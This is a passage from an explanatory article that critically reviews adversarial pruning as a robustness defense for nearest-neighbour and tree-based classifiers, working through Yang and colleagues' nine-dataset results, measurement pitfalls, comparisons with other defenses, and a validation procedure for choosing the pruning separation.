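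Perfectly separated data can still contain too little information to learn a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of distributions. In each distribution, the label depends on the signs of certain features, which no change smaller than 1 can flip, so a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. By the midpoint argument, pruning at that radius would delete nothing. Another feature's sign always equals the label, so a linear classifier with 100% plain accuracy is easy to learn. But the robust rule differs between distributions, and every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family.

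## Robustness gained and accuracy lost on standard datasets

The main test of adversarial pruning is the experiment Yang and colleagues published with the method in 2020. At their main setting, pruning increased the average change an attack had to make to an input for all four classifiers on all nine datasets. The effect on accuracy ranged from a small gain to a loss of more than 30 percentage points. On at least one dataset, the more robust classifiers were hardly more accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

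### Nine datasets and four classifiers

Each dataset has two classes. Halfmoon and fourclass are artificial, with two features each. Four others contain records of credit applications (australian), breast tumours (cancer), patches of forest (covtype) and patients tested for diabetes (diabetes). The remaining three contain images. One has the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST (mnist17), and the other two are from Fashion-MNIST, one with dresses and sandals (f-mnist35) and one with T-shirts and shirts (f-mnist06). Yang and colleagues reduced the images to 25 features by principal component analysis and scaled all features to the range 0 to 1.

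Four classifiers were trained on each dataset, with and without pruning: 1-NN, 3-NN, a decision tree and a random forest. All four used the same pruned set. The trees had a maximum depth of 5, and the forests had 100 trees.

The researchers measured plain accuracy on 200 held-out examples per dataset. To measure robustness, they attacked 100 test examples that the classifier had labelled correctly. They drew a new sample for each classifier, so they may have attacked the pruned and unpruned versions on different inputs. They used the maximum-coordinate norm both to measure the size of the attacks and to find the conflicts.

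### Exact values and upper estimates

All four classifiers divide the input space into regions with flat sides and return a single label within each region. The region-based attack uses a linear program to find the point nearest the input in each region with a different label. It then returns the closest of these points, so no smaller change can alter the label. The attack is fast enough for 1-NN, which has one region per training example, and for a single tree, which has one per leaf, so the robustness figures for these two classifiers are exact for the inputs tested.

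A 3-NN classifier with 2,000 training examples has up to 1.3 billion regions. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has up to 10^150 combinations of leaves, although most are empty. For these classifiers, Yang and colleagues searched only the regions around the nearest training examples with a different label, 50 for 3-NN and 100 for forests. This search can miss a closer region that contains no training example, so the resulting robustness figures are upper estimates.

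A classifier's empirical robustness is the average size of the change over the 100 inputs. The defense score is the empirical robustness of the defended classifier divided by that of the undefended one, so a score above 1 means the defense increased robustness. For 1-NN on the australian data, pruning raised empirical robustness from 0.151 to 0.249, a score of 1.65.

### A separation of 0.3 means an attack radius of 0.15

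Yang and colleagues used a setting of 0.3 for all nine datasets because they found it balanced robustness and accuracy. They call this number r in the paper and in the instructions for their code, but it is probably the whole distance between differently labelled examples.

The clearest evidence comes from f-mnist35, which has 6,000 training examples in each class. At a setting of 0.5, pruning kept 8,139 of the 12,000 examples, so it must have kept some from both classes. If the setting were r, pruning could only have kept examples from one class. The setting is therefore 2r, so 0.3 corresponds to r = 0.15.

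### Results at a separation of 0.3

These are the results for 1-NN, with exact robustness figures:

| Dataset | Training examples | Kept | Share kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Defense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 490 | 458 | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 1.65 |
| cancer | 483 | 473 | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.41 |
| covtype | 2,000 | 1,417 | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.38 |
| diabetes | 568 | 379 | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 4.69 |
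| f-mnist06 | 12,000 | 7,348 | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 2.59 |
| f-mnist35 | 12,000 | 10,477 | 87% | 100% | 98.0% | 1.19 |
| fourclass | 662 | 453 | 68% | 100% | 75.0% | 3.09 |
| halfmoon | 2,000 | 1,144 | 57% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 2.78 |
| mnist17 | 13,007 | 11,128 | 86% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 1.39 |

Pruning worked best on the australian and cancer datasets, where it deleted few examples and made 1-NN clearly more robust without reducing accuracy. On mnist17 and f-mnist35, robustness improved less and accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. The deleted MNIST images include ones and sevens that look alike. On fourclass, the average attack had to be three times as large to succeed after pruning, but test accuracy fell from 100% to 75%.

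The other three classifiers followed a similar pattern:

| Dataset | 3-NN accuracy | 3-NN score | Tree accuracy | Tree score | Forest accuracy | Forest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 80.5% → 81.5% | 1.20 | 85.5% → 83.5% | 2.37 | 84.5% → 84.0% | 1.04 |
| cancer | 97.5% → 96.0% | 1.39 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 1.19 | 97.0% → 96.5% | 1.26 |
| covtype | 75.0% → 68.5% | 3.31 | 71.5% → 68.0% | 4.51 | 75.0% → 68.0% | 2.13 |
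| diabetes | 75.5% → 65.5% | 2.97 | 71.5% → 67.0% | 2.22 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 2.22 |
| f-mnist06 | 79.5% → 75.0% | 1.75 | 80.5% → 77.0% | 2.57 | 79.0% → 75.5% | 1.77 |
| f-mnist35 | 100% → 98.5% | 1.15 | 99.5% → 94.0% | 2.06 | 100% → 92.5% | 1.41 |
| fourclass | 99.5% → 75.0% | 3.09 | 90.0% → 68.0% | 3.04 | 98.0% → 66.5% | 3.59 |
| halfmoon | 94.0% → 84.5% | 1.92 | 95.0% → 67.0% | 2.58 | 93.0% → 75.5% | 1.82 |
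| mnist17 | 98.5% → 96.0% | 1.13 | 97.5% → 95.5% | 1.32 | 97.0% → 94.5% | 1.26 |

Averaged over the nine datasets, accuracy fell by 5 points for 1-NN, 7 for 3-NN, 7.5 for trees and 9 for forests. Trees and forests can lose much more than 1-NN from the same deletions. On halfmoon, the tree lost 28 points and 1-NN lost 8.

The share of examples kept is also the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach on the training examples at radius 0.15. On halfmoon this limit is 57%, and always giving the same label scores about 50%, so an attack of this size is too large for any defense to help much. On the cancer data the limit is 98%, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

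### Smaller and larger separations

Yang and colleagues also tried separations of 0.1 and 0.5. These are the results for 1-NN:

| Dataset | Kept at 0.1 | Accuracy | Score | Kept at 0.5 | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 484 | 80.0% | 1.07 | 427 | 82.5% | 2.06 |
| cancer | 483 | 95.0% | 1.00 | 458 | 96.5% | 1.91 |
| covtype | 1,904 | 70.0% | 1.09 | 1,384 | 67.5% | 5.24 |
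| diabetes | 535 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 370 | 66.0% | 10.71 |
| f-mnist06 | 11,509 | 82.0% | 1.07 | 6,000 | 49.5% | none |
| f-mnist35 | 11,999 | 100% | 1.00 | 8,139 | 94.5% | 1.39 |
| fourclass | 559 | 96.0% | 1.19 | 442 | 56.5% | none |
| halfmoon | 1,702 | 91.5% | 2.60 | 1,004 | 48.0% | none |
| mnist17 | 13,004 | 97.5% | 1.03 | 6,783 | 81.0% | 1.69 |

The best separation depends on the dataset. On halfmoon, a separation of 0.1 gave almost the whole gain in robustness and lowered accuracy by half a point, while 0.3 lowered it by 8 points. At 0.5, the classifiers for halfmoon, fourclass and f-mnist06 were useless. But on the australian and cancer data, 0.5 gave the highest scores with no loss of accuracy.

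On covtype, raising the separation from 0.3 to 0.5 deleted only 33 more examples, probably because 44 of its 54 features are binary, such as whether the soil is of a certain type. Two examples that differ in any of these are 1 apart and can't conflict at either setting. Yang and colleagues recommend converting binary features before pruning in the maximum-coordinate norm, but they list covtype with all 54 features. An attack that changes a soil type by 0.3 doesn't correspond to anything real, so the high covtype scores are hard to interpret.

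A larger separation doesn't always make a tree more robust. On the australian data, the tree's score was 2.77 at a separation of 0.1, 2.37 at 0.3 and 6.43 at 0.5. At 0.1, deleting six examples raised the average change from 0.070 to 0.194. This fits the earlier finding that a tree's robustness depends on where its thresholds are, since a few deletions can make it split on a different feature.

### High scores from nearly constant classifiers

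At a separation of 0.3, the highest 1-NN score is 4.69, on diabetes, where the pruned classifier was 66.0% accurate. The 3-NN classifier at 0.5 had the same accuracy, and it always predicted the more common label. Pruning kept 379 examples at 0.3, only nine more than at 0.5, so the 1-NN classifier at 0.3 probably gave almost every input the same label.

Robust accuracy can't exceed plain accuracy, and a constant classifier keeps its 66.0% under any attack. The pruned 1-NN, 3-NN and forest have plain accuracy no higher than that, so they can't beat the constant classifier at any radius on these test examples. The pruned tree was right on two more examples than the constant classifier. At a separation of 0.5, the average change needed to alter the forest's answer was 0.71, nearly three quarters of a feature's range. A classifier that almost never changes its answer can easily reach such a figure.

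The defense score can also rise because it leaves out the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label A below 0.5 and B above. A boundary at 0.5 classifies everything correctly, and the average distance from an input to the boundary is 0.25. If the boundary moves to 0.25, the inputs between 0.25 and 0.5 are misclassified and no longer count, and the average distance for the others is 0.375. The defense score is 0.375/0.25 = 1.5, but accuracy has dropped from 100% to 75%, and robust accuracy at radius 0.1 has dropped from 80% to 65%. The new boundary has higher robust accuracy only at radii above 0.25.

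Yang and colleagues also plot accuracy against attack size, using the 100 examples that each classifier originally labelled correctly. Every curve therefore starts at 100% and does not show the lost accuracy. Multiplying each curve by the classifier's plain accuracy would give an estimate of robust accuracy.

The published averages set upper limits on robust accuracy. After pruning, 1-NN on f-mnist06 had an average radius of 0.075, so at most half of the attacked inputs had a radius of 0.15 or more. Plain accuracy was 76.5%, so robust accuracy at radius 0.15 was at most about 38%. The limit for any classifier on the training set is 61%. By the same calculation, pruned 1-NN reached at most 62% on mnist17 and 58% on f-mnist35, where the limits for any classifier are 86% and 87%.

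### Euclidean neighbours and maximum-coordinate attacks

One likely reason for this shortfall is that the k-NN classifiers in the experiment find neighbours by Euclidean distance, while the pruning and the attacks use the maximum-coordinate norm. Every kept example is guaranteed a robustness radius of at least r only if all three use the same distance.

Suppose two kept images have different labels and differ by 0.3 in one feature and by 0.05 in each of the other 24. They are 0.3 apart in the maximum-coordinate norm, so pruning at that separation can keep both. If an attacker shifts every feature of the first image by 0.05 towards the second, the altered image is at Euclidean distance 0.25 from both originals, so it lies on the boundary between them after a change of 0.05 instead of 0.15.

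This is the worst case for 25 features. With d features and a separation of s, the guaranteed radius at a kept example is s/(1 + √d). With two features and s = 0.3, that radius is 0.124, so the mismatch matters much less for fourclass and halfmoon than for the images.

Using the maximum-coordinate norm to find neighbours would restore the guarantee of 0.15, but the regions would then generally not be convex, and the region-based attack requires convex regions. Another solution is to use Euclidean distance for the pruning, the classifier and the attack.

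### Small test sets and a single random split

With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points. The 1.5-point gain for 1-NN on the australian data is a difference of three examples, and the one-point loss on mnist17 is a difference of two. The drop on fourclass is a difference of fifty examples, which is far too large to be chance. The code's instructions give a single random seed for reproducing the paper's numbers, so the results probably come from one split of each dataset.

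The paper gives no margin of error for the defense scores, but its results at a separation of 0.1 allow a rough estimate. On mnist17, pruning deleted 3 of 13,007 examples, and the forest's score was 0.92. On f-mnist35, it deleted one example, and the tree and the forest both scored 0.96. So few deletions probably had little real effect, which suggests that the random choice of test inputs and randomness in training can move a score by several percent. The forest's score of 1.04 on the australian data is therefore no evidence of an improvement.

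### How far off the estimates can be

The approximate attack seems fairly accurate for 3-NN. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, reran it on images of the digits 3 and 5, using all 784 pixels and Euclidean distance. For 1-NN, its average perturbation was 2.475, the same as the exact attack's. For 3-NN, it averaged 2.986 and took eleven hours, while their own gradient-based attack averaged 2.967 and took five minutes. The difference was larger for 5-NN, at 3.247 against 3.091.

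Two attacks agree on 3-NN, but this doesn't prove that either finds close to the smallest change that fools the classifier. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack overestimated that change by 11% for 1-NN, the only case with an exact answer. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues later proposed a geometric search for the smallest change in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, which could be used to check the 3-NN scores.

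The forest estimates are less reliable. On the undefended f-mnist35 forest, the region-based attack needed an average change of 0.246, but a black-box attack in the same study, which could only query the classifier, needed 0.188. On the australian forest, the figures were 0.446 and 0.364. A defense score divides one such estimate by another, so it can be too high or too low.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compared the approximate region-based attack with exact results for boosted trees. They tested ordinary models and models trained with robust splitting, which chooses thresholds that still separate the classes well under attack. Dividing the average change for the robust model by that for the ordinary one gives a defense score for each attack:

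| Dataset | Exact: ordinary | Exact: robust | Exact score | Estimate: ordinary | Estimate: robust | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.401 | 1.81 | 0.247 | 0.405 | 1.64 |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.112 | 2.00 | 0.113 | 0.138 | 1.22 |
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.045 | 1.61 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 1.08 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.065 | 0.313 | 4.82 | 0.963 | 0.671 | 0.70 |

The approximate attack was further off for the ordinary models, so it understated the benefit of robust splitting on all nine datasets with figures for both kinds of model. For the digits 2 and 6, it made a nearly fivefold improvement look like a loss. The models were boosted trees, some of them very large, so the attack's errors may have been smaller for Yang and colleagues' forests.

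An attack that searches only part of the space tends to overestimate robustness. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes the same problem when an otherwise exact search is allowed to change only some of the features.

More accurate measurements of forests' robustness are now practical. Zhang and colleagues' attack searches combinations of leaves, changing one tree's leaf at a time as long as this brings the altered input closer to the original. On random forests, the Euclidean distances it found were within 7% of the exact minimum on the datasets from breast-cancer to covtype. The exact calculation took 0.04 seconds per input on diabetes and 30 seconds on covtype.

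### Pruning compared with other defenses

Yang and colleagues compared pruning with three other defenses. The first was retraining on attacked copies of the training examples. The second, for 1-NN, was Wang and colleagues' confident-point method, which first protects examples whose neighbours clearly agree on a label. The third, for trees and forests, was robust splitting.

Retraining made nearest-neighbour classifiers less robust in 16 of 18 cases. But it made trees and forests more robust (a score above 1) in 12 of 18 cases, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that retraining usually does worse than no defense doesn't hold for those classifiers. Many of the gains for forests were too small to mean much, but on the australian data the retrained tree scored 2.36, almost the same as the pruned tree's 2.37.

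The confident-point method tied with pruning on four datasets (australian, covtype, diabetes and fourclass) and scored lower on the other five. The largest gaps were on halfmoon, where it scored 2.00 to pruning's 2.78, and f-mnist06, where it scored 1.93 to pruning's 2.59. The ties probably occur because both methods delete the same examples when the confident-point method finds none to protect. Yang and colleagues attribute pruning's lead to its being designed to maximize robust accuracy rather than plain accuracy.

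Pruning scored higher than robust splitting on six of the nine datasets for trees and seven of nine for forests:

| Dataset | Tree, robust splitting | Tree, pruning | Forest, robust splitting | Forest, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 5.86 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| cancer | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| covtype | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| diabetes | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| f-mnist06 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
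| f-mnist35 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| fourclass | 1.23 | 3.04 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
| halfmoon | 1.98 | 2.58 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| mnist17 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

The paper gives no accuracy figures for the other methods, so these scores don't show that pruning is the better defense. On fourclass, where pruning had its biggest lead for trees, accuracy fell from 90% to 68%. If robust splitting kept most of the original accuracy there, many users would prefer it despite its lower score.

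The settings weren't equivalent either. Yang and colleagues set robust splitting and retraining to 0.3 to match pruning. For those two methods, 0.3 is the size of the attack, but for pruning it appears to be the distance between examples, which corresponds to an attack of 0.15. Robust splitting was therefore set for attacks twice as large. With a threshold at 0.5, it assumed an attacker could move any example between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold.

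The forest comparison also relies on the approximate attack, which understated the benefit of robust splitting in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The tree scores are exact, so the six-to-three result for trees is more trustworthy than the seven-to-two result for forests.

### Later tests of pruning

There appears to be no published replication of the nine-dataset study. The original code's instructions also appear to contain an error that could affect a replication. The defense score is the pruned classifier's result divided by the undefended classifier's result, but the instructions use the retrained classifier's result as the divisor. For 1-NN on the australian data, following the instructions would give about 2.6 instead of 1.65.

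*Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs* (2021) tested the confident-point method again, on abalone, half-moon and MNIST data. The method improved k-NN in every case. But against attackers who knew the model, a classifier that spreads labels along a graph of nearby examples was more accurate than k-NN with or without the defense.

Nearest neighbours can also do well without pruning when the classes are far apart. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared 1-NN with TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training for neural networks, on 135 two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. 1-NN had higher accuracy under attack on average. It was also more robust than almost all of 69 robust networks from a public leaderboard when the perturbations differed slightly from those the networks had trained on. These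 experiments used ordinary 1-NN, so they are not evidence for or against deleting data.

### Choosing the separation on validation data

Since no single separation suits every dataset, it makes sense to choose one by experiment. The defense score is a poor guide, because it would favour 0.5 on diabetes, where 1-NN scored 10.71 and was no more accurate than a constant classifier. Robust accuracy at the attack radius of interest is a better criterion:

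1. Choose the norm and the largest change ρ that an attacker could plausibly make.
2. Set aside validation examples and leave them unpruned.
3. Prune the remaining data at several separations, from zero to somewhat above 2ρ, and train the classifier on each pruned set.
4. Measure robust accuracy at radius ρ on all the validation examples, and count every misclassified example as a failure.
5. Pick the separation with the highest robust accuracy. If several are too close to tell apart, pick the smallest of them.

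Pruning the validation examples would remove the hardest cases and make every separation look better than it is. The candidates should include a constant classifier, since it may perform best on a dataset like diabetes. If it does, either ρ is too large for the data or the features don't separate the classes well enough.

The theory suggests a separation of 2ρ for very large training sets. With less data, the best value may be higher or lower. A larger separation can make up for test inputs that lie far from any training example, while a smaller one leaves more data to learn from.

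Validation sets are often small, so it helps to compare the classifiers on the same examples. Suppose that, out of 200 examples, 20 are classified correctly and robustly only at one separation and 10 only at another. The difference is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.7, which is weak evidence that the first separation is better. With 2,000 examples and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.9. On a dataset with a few hundred examples, cross-validation uses the data better, as long as each training portion is pruned separately.

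Wang and colleagues chose their radius in a similar way. Yang and colleagues don't mention a validation set, so they may have chosen 0.3 using the same test examples they used for the results. The final results should come from examples that weren't used to make that choice.
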